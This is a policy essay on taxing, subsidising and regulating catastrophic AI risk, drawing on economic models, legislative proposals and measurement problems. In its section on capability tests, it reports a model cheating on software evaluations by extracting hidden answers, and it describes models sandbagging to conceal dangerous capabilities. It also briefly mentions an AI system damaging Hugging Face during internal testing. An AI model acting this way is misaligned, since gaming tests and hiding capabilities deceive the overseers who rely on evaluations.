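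Taking back tax benefits works somewhat like a penalty, but a limited one, because a developer can't lose more than it received, and a developer that never claimed a benefit has nothing to return. The threat would be stronger if it covered ordinary research credits and other tax breaks as well as the safety credit. The abstract of an earlier draft, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, listed "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as a separate mechanism, but the abstract of the published article doesn't mention them.

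Some of Arbel's other proposals need no tax credit. He would give developers with good safety records priority in government purchasing and award a presidential medal to perhaps three organizations a year. To address the public-good problem, he also suggests requiring the inventor of a safety method to license it to rivals, who would pay a modest royalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead have taxpayers reward the inventor for publishing the method.

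### Direct grants

Governments can also pay for research directly. This avoids the problem of loss-making companies and lets governments fund universities and independent researchers. The sums so far are small. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a grant program for alignment research in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders.

*January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described a spending package with at least $55 million for AI measurement programs at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The package allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI systems. Better measurement would help any government that wanted to tax risk or certify safety, though neither sum is a grant for alignment research.

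### Taxes to share the gains

The largest proposed tax would give the public a 50% stake in the biggest AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in June 2026 as the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay the tax once, in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

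Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI companies equal to 50 percent of their stock, which his office estimates would create a fund worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 5 percent dividend would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt people.

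The bill adopts an idea from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who say in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that it would raise revenue, redistribute wealth and give the public a voice in how AI companies behave. Only the last could make AI systems safer. The tax itself would take the same share of stock from careful and reckless developers, so it would give neither a reason to change. The commission could order more caution, but it would also manage a fund that depended on the companies' profits.

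### Taxes on data centers

Other proposals respond to data centers' use of electricity, land and water. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A 100-megawatt center running at full power all year would pay about $8.8 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing, public lands and hazardous waste cleanup. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a similar tax that rises with a data center's energy use. According to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, Warren wants families to recover some of what they pay in higher utility bills.

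Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centers' gross receipts, meaning their revenue before expenses. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a "low single-digit" tax. It would also deny new data centers several tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it.

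A gross-receipts tax can take a large share of profit even at a low rate. A data center with $100 million in revenue and $10 million in profit would pay $3 million, or 30 percent of its profit, under a 3 percent tax. Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed 10 percent rate would take all of its profit unless it raised its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even Wyden's rate could push total taxes above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country.

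Wyden's staff also dealt with companies that run AI systems in their own data centers and so have no sale to tax. The largest operators would pay tax on at least a minimum amount of receipts, which the government would calculate from their costs plus a normal profit. This rule could cover a model that its developer never meant to sell, like the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But it would tax the computing that monitors an AI system as heavily as the computing that trains one.

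Wyden's staff wrote that the tax would not end data center development, and they wanted it to raise steady revenue. It would therefore work best if companies kept building, whereas a tax meant to deter a dangerous activity should be judged partly by how much of that activity stops.

Several other bills would only remove tax breaks. A bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley would exclude data centers from tax benefits for investing in poor areas. One from Republican Senator Bernie Moreno would tax state and local incentives for large AI data centers at 100 percent. One from Democratic Senator Mark Warner would deny AI data centers bonus depreciation. The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

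Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress, approving a measure that Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. The state senate's June 2026 proposal would instead have charged data centers $35 to $45 for each kilowatt of backup-generator capacity they were permitted to run. Mountain Media News' *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption* reported that senators expected it to raise $1.8 billion over two years. The dirtiest generators faced the highest rate, so the plan resembled a Pigouvian tax on pollution, although it charged for permitted capacity rather than actual emissions.

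### Taxes to protect workers

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, from August 2026, would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI system processes. The tax rate would depend on national unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, health care, housing construction and scientific research.

Casar argues that a token tax would raise money even if employers fired workers before AI companies made a profit (quoted in Common Dreams, *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*). A loss-making developer could therefore owe a token tax even if it received nothing from a tax credit. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a similar tax of a fraction of a cent per unit of data to fund jobs and a state wealth fund.

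Casar's tax has little connection with catastrophic risk because its rate would depend on unemployment, not on how dangerous AI systems are. A developer that built a dangerous system during a period of full employment would still pay a low rate.

### Taxes on catastrophic risk

No government appears to have enacted a tax aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Surveys of federal proposals by Leddy and Akin don't list a bill for one, and neither does Mayer Brown's survey, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Some existing proposals would slow AI development by making computing more expensive, whether or not the computing is dangerous.

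American legislators who worry about AI catastrophe have mostly proposed bans. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban AI models capable of surpassing human cognition, according to Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026). Akin also mentions a bill that would stop the construction of large AI data centers until federal safeguards were in place. Although Sanders and Casar had both already proposed AI taxes, they chose a ban for the most dangerous systems, which is close to the legal ceiling that Oates and Baumol recommended.

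### Whether rewards are easier to pass

Arbel favors rewards partly for political reasons. In AI Frontiers, in April 2026, he wrote that the industry's lobbyists had organized against even light regulation. A tax credit avoids this resistance, he argued, because it adds nothing to companies' costs. Senators can support it as an investment in American leadership without arguing for restrictions on American companies. He also expects the research to produce tests and standards that would make later regulation more effective.

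Americans for Responsible Innovation had acted on similar reasoning a year earlier. Axios reported that the group was urging Republicans, who then had almost no interest in new AI rules, to include its credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation package. The law Congress passed in July 2025 didn't include it. That is only one attempt, but it suggests that a lack of opposition is not enough to get a credit into law.

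Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Faivre and Cen count access to this procedure as a major advantage of taxing AI over regulating it. A tax credit has the same advantage because it also changes the federal budget. A bill that only required developers to test their systems would probably not qualify, since Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental.

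The politics have shifted since Arbel wrote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Akin reports that voters favored limits on data centers in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November. Hawley and Moreno are also attacking the industry's tax breaks. A new tax break for AI developers, even one meant to promote safety, could therefore be harder to win support for than a tax.

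The ordinary research credit, which a safety credit would supplement, has also drawn criticism. In October, a bipartisan group of House members asked the Treasury to examine reports that companies were claiming it for the costs of developing data centers. Wyden's draft bill, released that month, would deny data centers the credit altogether. The Cato Institute, which opposes his tax, would repeal the credit for every company. Arbel's argument still holds as a comparison between rewards and mandates, but it offers much weaker support for the idea that rewards are more popular than taxes.

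But Democrats can't enact a tax on their own. They could pass one through reconciliation from January 2027, but President Trump could veto it, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) expects most legislation in the new Congress to need support from both parties, and considers another Republican reconciliation bill before that Congress begins increasingly unlikely. Mayer Brown thinks a data center tax has a better chance as part of a larger bill, such as one to renew highway spending, for which Congress must find more than $100 billion.

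In November, Trump said that American companies building AI data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax", but WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reported that he gave no details and hadn't yet told his officials. Such a tax would encourage companies to build at home but would not make their AI systems safer.

A single bill could also tax the industry and subsidize safety research. If developers spent $2 billion a year on qualifying research, a 25 percent credit on all of it would cost $500 million a year, about a sixth of what Warner's bill would raise in an average year. The combination might appeal to both Republicans who oppose tax breaks for data centers and Democrats who want safer AI. In August, Wyden's staff asked for suggestions on how to spend the revenue from his tax, saying only that people harmed by AI's economic effects should be a priority.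 They could add safety research as another use of the revenue without changing who pays the tax.

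## How large would a tax on catastrophic risk have to be, and could it be collected?

To tax a catastrophic risk, a government needs to know how much damage the catastrophe would do and how much a particular AI system adds to its probability. Economists have a fairly standard way of estimating the damage, at least when it consists of deaths, but nobody has a reliable way of estimating the added probability, and the size of the tax depends heavily on it.

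### The price of a small risk of death

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying values his life at $10 million in this sense. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States.

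If the 1 percent risk is spread over two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP each year on reducing catastrophic AI risk could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Spending that removed only a fifth of the risk, for example, would be worth about 1 percent of GDP. In most scenarios of Jones's formal model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 1 percent is $300 billion a year and 5 percent is $1.5 trillion.

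Jones compares these sums with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP while facing a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. The comparison makes his range look less extravagant, but it also implies a much lower price for a life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, but 4 percent of GDP was only about $2,600 per person. A tax on AI risk based on the pandemic response would therefore be less than a tenth of one based on $10 million a life. I put little weight on that lower figure, because Americans in 2020 were not choosing how much to pay for a known reduction in risk.

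### From a life to a tax bill

Jones's percentages concern what a whole country should spend on AI risk, while a tax has to reflect the harm that one developer adds. Suppose a new system adds 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, to the chance that all 340 million Americans die. The expected loss is 34,000 lives, or $340 billion at $10 million a life. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out people in other countries, who would also be in danger, and everyone not yet born.

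In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure is unaudited, comes from unnamed sources, and projects recent sales over a full year instead of adding up a year's revenue. Taken at face value, it is about a fifth of the tax. The table shows how the result changes if the added probability is ten times lower or higher.

| Added chance that all Americans die | Expected deaths | Tax | Tax as a share of $70 billion in revenue |
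|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $34 billion | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $340 billion | 486% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | 4,857% |

Only the smallest of these taxes is less than the company's $70 billion revenue, and a developer that spends most of its revenue on computing and staff could not pay even that one without passing much of the cost on to customers. The tax would equal all of the company's revenue at an added risk of about one in 49,000, and almost a tenth of it at one in 500,000.

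A correctly calculated tax can therefore amount to a ban. That is the right result when a system would do more expected harm than good. But a system can be worth much more to its users than they pay for it. Suppose customers and the wider economy gain $400 billion from a system that earns its developer $70 billion. A tax of $340 billion, equal to the expected harm, would stop the project even though society would have gained $60 billion on balance. Weil's suggestion that governments subsidize benefits developers cannot charge for would solve this problem, but officials would then have to measure those benefits as well as the risk.

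The developer can also reduce the tax by reducing the risk. If it cut the added probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million, it would owe $3.4 billion instead of $340 billion, so it would have a reason to spend many billions on reducing the risk. A ban doesn't give it that reason. However, the incentive works only if officials can tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk of an event that has never happened.

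### Waiting for the harm

A government could avoid estimating the probability by taxing the actual damage after it occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues examine this ex-post tax in their model, where the developer bears only one household's share of the harm. Every household that uses the AI system slightly harms all the others, for instance by spreading false information. The developer, as the only seller, charges users all that the system is worth to them.

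Suppose a million households would each pay $100 for the system. The developer is willing to sell to one more household as long as the sale does less than $100 of harm to the developer itself. Society should want the sale only if it does less than about a hundredth of a cent of harm to each household, because a million households suffer that harm.

An ex-post tax equal to the harm done to all households closes this gap. The developer then earns the value of the system minus all the damage, which equals society's gain, so it will make the right choices about how far to go beyond existing technology, whether to test the system on a small group, and whether to release or withdraw it. Officials don't have to forecast anything, because the developer does the forecasting and pays if it is wrong.

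This result depends on full liability, which Guerreiro and colleagues consider impossible to enforce. They therefore also study a tax that cannot exceed the developer's revenue. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, so society should not want the system released. But the developer would owe at most $10 billion after a disaster, so its expected tax is only $100 million and it releases the system. It may also skip testing, since much of what a test could reveal concerns damage it would never have to pay for. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody could collect the tax at all.

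### Charging in advance

In the same example, an ex-ante tax would be $50 billion, which the developer cannot pay. Taking all $10 billion of its revenue would be enough to stop the release, because the developer would earn nothing and still suffer its small share of the harm. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent instead, the tax would be $5 billion. The developer would pay it, release the system and keep $5 billion, and society would gain the same amount.

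In the 2024 version of the model, an ex-ante tax still works under limited liability because the developer is unable to pay only when the expected harm to others exceeds its revenue. Since its revenue equals the full value of the system to users, society would always be better off without a system whose developer cannot pay the tax.

The argument is weaker when the developer has competitors. Suppose users value a system at $10 billion, but competition holds its revenue to $4 billion, and the expected harm is $6 billion. Society would gain $4 billion from the release, but the tax would take all the developer's revenue and the developer would withdraw the system. The model also assumes that the developer would suffer at least slightly from the harm. Otherwise, once the tax had taken all its revenue, the developer would be indifferent between releasing the system and withdrawing it.

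Guerreiro and colleagues also note that developers may have to pay large taxes for harm that never occurs. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent, 999 out of 1,000 such payments would be for disasters that did not happen. Insurance premiums work the same way, but a homeowner can look up how often houses burn down. A developer billed $5 billion would have good reason to challenge the risk estimate in court, and the government would have no record of past catastrophes to defend it with.

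By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had found that limited liability also causes problems for an ex-ante tax. In the 2024 version, testing a system on a tiny group was as informative as testing it on a large one. In the 2025 version, a larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but it also exposes more people to harm. Once the tax has taken all the revenue from a test, the developer bears only its own share of the extra harm from adding testers, so it tests the system on too many people. The tax still leads to the right decision about whether to release the system after the test.

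The excess can be large. In one version of the formula for test size, tripling the ratio of benefits to costs, as the developer sees them, makes the test nine times larger. This growth stops once the test is large enough that it is certain to produce information.

### When the developer thinks the system is safe

So far, the government and the developer have agreed about the probability of harm. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that AI experts disagree widely, with Geoffrey Hinton warning of serious danger and Yann LeCun considering such fears exaggerated. They assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and that neither side persuades the other.

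An ex-post tax deters too little when the developer thinks a catastrophe is less likely than the government does, even if the developer can pay in full. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and might do $1 trillion of damage. The government puts the chance of that damage at 2 percent and the developer puts it at 0.5 percent. The developer expects to pay $5 billion in tax and make $5 billion in profit after tax, so it releases the system. The government expects the release to do $20 billion of damage and leave society $10 billion worse off. A developer that saw no danger at all would ignore the tax.

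An ex-ante tax works better, because the government can use its own estimate and charge $20 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the ideal tax also needs a correction for the developer's beliefs, since an optimistic developer underestimates the harm it will suffer itself. This gives developers a reason to feign pessimism to get a smaller bill. But for the decision to release a system, the correction is tiny in their model. If $1 trillion of damage fell equally on 130 million American households, each would lose about $7,700. A developer that suffered like one household could save no more than that on its $20 billion tax by lying. A real developer with $100 billion in assets at stake could save more, because the correction would be $1.5 billion at the probabilities above.

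The more serious problem arises before the release, when the developer decides how much to test. Suppose an approved system would be worth $10 billion after subtracting all expected harm. The government thinks the system has a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and the developer thinks the chance is 90 percent. The government therefore values the information from a test at $5 billion, while the developer values it at $9 billion, so the developer is willing to expose too many people to get it. To correct this, the tax on testing would have to reflect the $4 billion difference. Even in the model, the developer could save billions by falsely claiming that it also saw only a 50 percent chance, because it would then avoid the extra charge.

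A government that charges a fixed amount per user, without knowing what each developer believes, can only set the rate for an average developer. The most optimistic developers will then test on too many people, and some of the others on too few. Other taxes can work better. In the 2025 model, developers make the right release decisions, whatever they believe, if the tax takes all the revenue from systems that fail their test and nothing from those that pass. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a tax that takes the developer's revenue unless it runs a test of exactly the right size. This works as well as regulation, mainly because it enforces a testing requirement.

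### Testing and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a two-stage policy of testing and approval. If a system is risky enough, the regulator limits the number of users in its first release. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model, whether optimistic or pessimistic, would like a larger test than the regulator allows and so tests up to the limit.

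Guerreiro and colleagues changed both their proposed policy and their claims for it between drafts. In the abstract of an early version, they recommended mandatory testing combined with liability for harm, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even under limited liability. In the September 2024 revision, they proposed testing and approval instead, but called the policy second-best because developers could still choose the wrong level of innovation. In the March 2025 version on Rebelo's page, they claimed that testing and approval achieve the social optimum.

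The 2025 version makes a stronger claim than the 2024 revision because its model is simpler. In the 2024 revision, the developer decides how far to go beyond existing technology before the regulator sees the system. The developer knows that it won't have to pay for the harm and that the regulator will approve any system that does more good than harm. Under fairly general conditions, it goes too far. The regulator could threaten to reject every system that differs from the ideal one, but the threat would not be credible, because once the developer had built a system that was good on balance, rejecting it would make society worse off. In the 2025 version, the developer has already designed the system, so the policy can't distort that decision.

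Requiring approval can stop the worst systems, but it does little to make the ones that pass safer. Suppose a finished system is worth $10 billion to its users and has an expected harm of $9 billion. The regulator should approve it. The developer could spend another $1 billion to reduce the expected harm to $2 billion, but it has no reason to do so once the system meets the standard for approval. An ex-ante tax would give it a reason, because the reduction in expected harm would cut its tax bill by $7 billion.

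The 2024 revision also contains an example in which testing makes more ambitious AI worthwhile. Society would prefer an innovation level of 0.16 without a test and 10.7 with one, because it could withdraw the system if the test went badly. An unregulated developer would choose 0.6 and release the system immediately. The numbers have no real-world units, and the example assumes that the test fully reveals the harm. Still, it shows that a cautious regulator would not necessarily want less innovation if it could rely on the tests.

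In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues view taxes somewhat more favorably. They say an ex-post tax works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and the government can enforce liability. They see this as a possible rationale for the American approach of relying on courts after harm occurs, and consider the European Union's testing rules and bans closer to their own policy. At least the last condition fails for a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage.

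### A catastrophe is different from the harms in the model

In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. This assumption is reasonable for fraud or false information, but much less so for a system that might escape its developer's control. Even a regulatory limit of zero users would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

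Small tests are also bad at detecting rare events. If a risk is one in 10,000 per trial, it takes about 30,000 independent trials without an accident to rule it out with 95 percent confidence. Each user's conversation might count as a trial for fraud, but for a catastrophe that could happen once in the life of a system, the trial is the whole release, which nobody can repeat 30,000 times. Testers can look for warning signs, such as deception or help with bioweapons, but they still have to judge how likely those signs are to lead to disaster.

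Guerreiro and colleagues cite an encouraging example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model, in a program called Project Glasswing, to learn about potential risks before a wider release. They say that people had often thought it implausible that firms would do this. The example suggests that some developers will run tests voluntarily, but it doesn't show that they would withdraw a profitable system if the results were bad.

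The approval policy also relies on being able to reverse a release. A developer can easily withdraw a system that runs only on its own computers, but not one that outsiders have copied. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case, in which the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The regulator cannot make a second decision based on what the test revealed, so it must estimate the risk before the release, as it would to set an ex-ante tax.

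An approval policy does not need quite as precise an estimate of harm as a tax does. If a system is worth $10 billion and its expected harm is between $50 billion and $500 billion, the regulator can reject it without knowing the exact figure. But a tax of either amount would also stop the release. Both policies require the regulator to measure catastrophic risk, and the advantage of the approval policy is that it controls the size of tests.

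Regulators would also need the staff and computing to interpret the tests. The 2024 revision cites a count of 71 large-scale AI models developed by companies on their own and two developed by government institutions. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that governments would have to invest heavily to catch up. A tax office would need the same investment to assess the expected harm of each new system.

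### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but that could easily have been far worse. These damages would cover the risk of the larger disaster, on top of compensation for the victim. The developer would then pay for catastrophic risks while it still existed and had money.

The practical advantage over a tax is that a court would assess only the systems that had caused harm, whereas a tax office would have to examine every advanced system beforehand. The court could also examine the system's records, the developer's internal warnings and the accident itself. Developers would still have a reason to do their own forecasting, as they would under an ex-post tax.

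To create the right incentive, punitive damages must equal the expected harm of the catastrophe divided by the chance of a near miss that reaches court. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all Americans, or an expected harm of $3.4 billion. If it has a 10 percent chance of causing such a near miss, the damages should be $34 billion, which a very large developer might be able to pay. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the damages should be $3.4 trillion, and limited liability is a problem again. Punitive damages therefore work best for risks that are small and usually give some warning, and would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without warning.

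American law would also have to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Even if a court awarded Hugging Face the full $100 million it asked OpenAI for, punitive damages at that ratio would be $900 million. This would match the expected harm from a one-in-4-million chance of killing all Americans, but only if the near miss had been certain to happen.

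Weil's approach has the same problem as an ex-post tax when a developer is optimistic, because the developer expects neither a catastrophe nor a near miss. Mandatory liability insurance, which Weil supports, would partly address this. The developer would have to pay a premium in advance, based on the insurer's view of the risk rather than its own. The premium would in effect be an ex-ante tax, set by the insurer, for harm up to the policy's limit. But insurers also have limited assets, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

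### Asking experts for a price

If private insurers won't cover the risk, the government could. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory government program that would cover developers' liability for catastrophes in return for a risk-based fee, which would work much like an ex-ante tax. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

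The method rewards honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts how the other experts will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a system's added risk exceeds one in 10,000. The experts predict on average that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Those who said yes earn a bonus, and those who said no lose money. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so each expert can expect to do best by giving their real opinion.

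Guerreiro and colleagues pointed out that developers have a reason to misstate their beliefs. The bonus solves this problem only if it is larger than what they could gain by lying. Suppose the government averages the estimates of 50 experts and arrives at a fee of $340 billion. If one of them works for the developer and changes his estimate from one in 10,000 to zero, the fee falls by $6.8 billion. No plausible bonus for honesty would be that large. The government could leave developers' employees off the panel, but it would lose the people who know most about the system.

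Honest experts can also be wrong, and they can disagree so much that the fee depends more on how the government combines their estimates than on what most of them estimate. If nine out of ten experts put the added risk at one in a million and the tenth puts it at one in 1,000, the fee is $3.4 billion using the median but about $343 billion using the average, nearly all of it because of the tenth expert. Economists would normally favor the average for calculating expected harm, but a developer could reasonably ask why a single expert should be able to shut it down.

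## Is safety effort easier to measure than risk?

Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, the way an inspector can weigh the coal a factory burns, so a government that wants to tax it must charge for something else that rises and falls with it. Faivre and Cen say that officials should be able to verify this tax base from records, that it should be as close as possible to the harm, and that the taxpayer must be able to reduce it. A subsidy for oversight also needs a base, such as reviewers' wages or the computing that a monitoring program uses. This spending leaves invoices, timesheets and computer logs. An auditor can check them without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely.

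### Computing, tokens and revenue

Governments already use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough guide to its capability and risk. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give two examples: the European Union's AI Act and an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. They add that the large cloud companies record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes into training a model or running one. A tax office could compare those records with the developer's own. But if the developer owns its data centers, both sets of records come from the same company.

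A larger training run usually produces a more capable model, but the relationship keeps changing. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the computing, its tax on computing falls by half, but the model is just as dangerous. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe a similar case. After American export controls cut the Chinese developer DeepSeek off from the best chips, it used more efficient designs to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this response because they want AI to use less energy and to be affordable for smaller companies. It would weaken a tax on catastrophic risk, because the tax base would shrink while more companies could afford to build a dangerous system.

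Faivre and Cen warn that if a government taxed only the largest training runs, developers would restructure to avoid any cutoff. If the tax began at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could stop just short and then improve the model with further training that officials might not count. A training tax also leaves out the computing used to run a finished model. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses roughly as much computing in a year to answer prompts as a developer needs to train a leading model.

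A tax on AI output sold would cover some of that use. Irwin and colleagues favor taxing tokens, mainly to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. They admit that tokens are not a standard unit. The number in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that divides it up. Only the developer can see all the tokens a model uses in hidden reasoning, so it could report too few. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the count from outside. If that fails, officials would base the tax on average use for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the system. Nobody has yet worked out how to do the outside checks or set the averages, so officials would need inspections from the start. A company that runs its own copy of a freely available model might escape the tax.

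Even a perfect count of tokens would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A tax on tokens would charge as much for a thousand tokens of holiday planning as for a thousand tokens of advice on growing a pathogen. It would also favor more powerful models. If a weak model needs a million tokens for a job and a stronger one needs 100,000, a customer who chooses the stronger model pays a tenth as much tax.

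Revenue is easier to audit because companies already keep accounts, although they can dispute which of their sales count as AI. Faivre and Cen suggest going by the company's marketing, so a company that sold its product as AI would pay tax on it and would have less reason to exaggerate. But a developer that made its system half as dangerous without changing its revenue would owe the same tax. A developer that gave its model away would owe nothing, even though it could never recall the copies. Taxing profit has the same weakness, and Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can move profit to countries with low taxes.

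### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of what a model can do, such as exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon, come closer to measuring the harm. But developers often report the results as levels instead of quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, from the flagship, Sol, to the fastest and cheapest, Luna. A tax based on these levels would charge Luna at the same rate as Sol. The tax would also jump from one level to the next, and the company paying it would decide each model's level.

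A numerical score would avoid the jump, but the score may depend on how testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete the software tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The table shows METR's results under three treatments of the cheating, and what a developer would owe under each if a government charged $10 million per hour of time horizon.

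| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $113 million |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $710 million |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – | over $2.7 billion |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower score, and its developer would pay less tax for worse behavior. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tax office would have to defend the wording of its test in court. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so scores in that range rest on very little evidence.

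A developer could also lower its tax by getting a worse score on purpose. Testers often need weeks to find out what a model can do, and a developer taxed on the result would have no reason to help them. The model itself might also deliberately underperform in a test and so conceal a dangerous capability until after its release, a behavior that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes as "sandbagging".

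Tests also mainly cover dangers people have already thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 170 covered only known risks with known triggers, while two tested for dangers nobody had foreseen.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test results that OpenAI had shared. A regulator could use that judgment to decide whether to approve a release, but a tax office could not use it to calculate how much tax to charge.

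### The first developer to reach a capability

Even an accurate measure of capability would not measure added risk. Suppose a developer releases the first model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, adding $10 billion in expected harm. When a second developer releases an equally capable model, most people who would misuse it already have the first one, so it adds only $1 billion. Both models used the same amount of computing and got the same test scores, so a flat-rate tax based on either measure would charge each developer $5.5 billion if it raised the right total.

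Both developers would then make the wrong decision. If the first model is worth $7 billion to its developer and to society, the developer pays the tax and releases it, and society loses $3 billion. If the second is worth $3 billion, its developer withdraws it, although society would have gained $2 billion from the release.

A higher rate for the first developer would help, but officials would have to know how soon its rivals would have released similar models. If the $10 billion is the harm expected over one year and a rival would have released a similar model after three months anyway, the first developer has added only about $2.5 billion. It would therefore have an incentive to tell the tax office that its rivals were close behind. The higher rate would also give developers a reason to wait, which might be welcome, but it would encourage them to conceal what their systems can do.

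This objection applies much more to misuse than to accidents. A developer that loses control of its own system creates a new danger no matter how many similar systems exist, and a less experienced follower might be more likely to lose control.

A subsidy that pays a percentage of oversight costs largely avoids the problem. In the earlier example, the right percentage depended on the share of the harm that fell on other people. If each developer bears a ninth of the harm it adds, a subsidy of eight ninths is right for both. The first developer buys more oversight because it has more harm to prevent, and officials don't have to know that it is first. The advantage disappears if the harm is so large that limited liability reduces the share the first developer bears, because that developer then needs a higher percentage than its followers.

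### What the records leave out

The broadest base for a subsidy is the money a developer spends on oversight. An invoice shows that the developer paid for a test, but not whether the test was any good. The developer has some reason to care about the test's quality because it pays part of the bill. A useless $9 million test costs it $6.75 million with a 25 percent credit, but only $1 million with a subsidy of eight ninths. The high rate that made the subsidy effective in the earlier example would therefore also make waste cheap, even if no developer relabelled its ordinary spending as safety.

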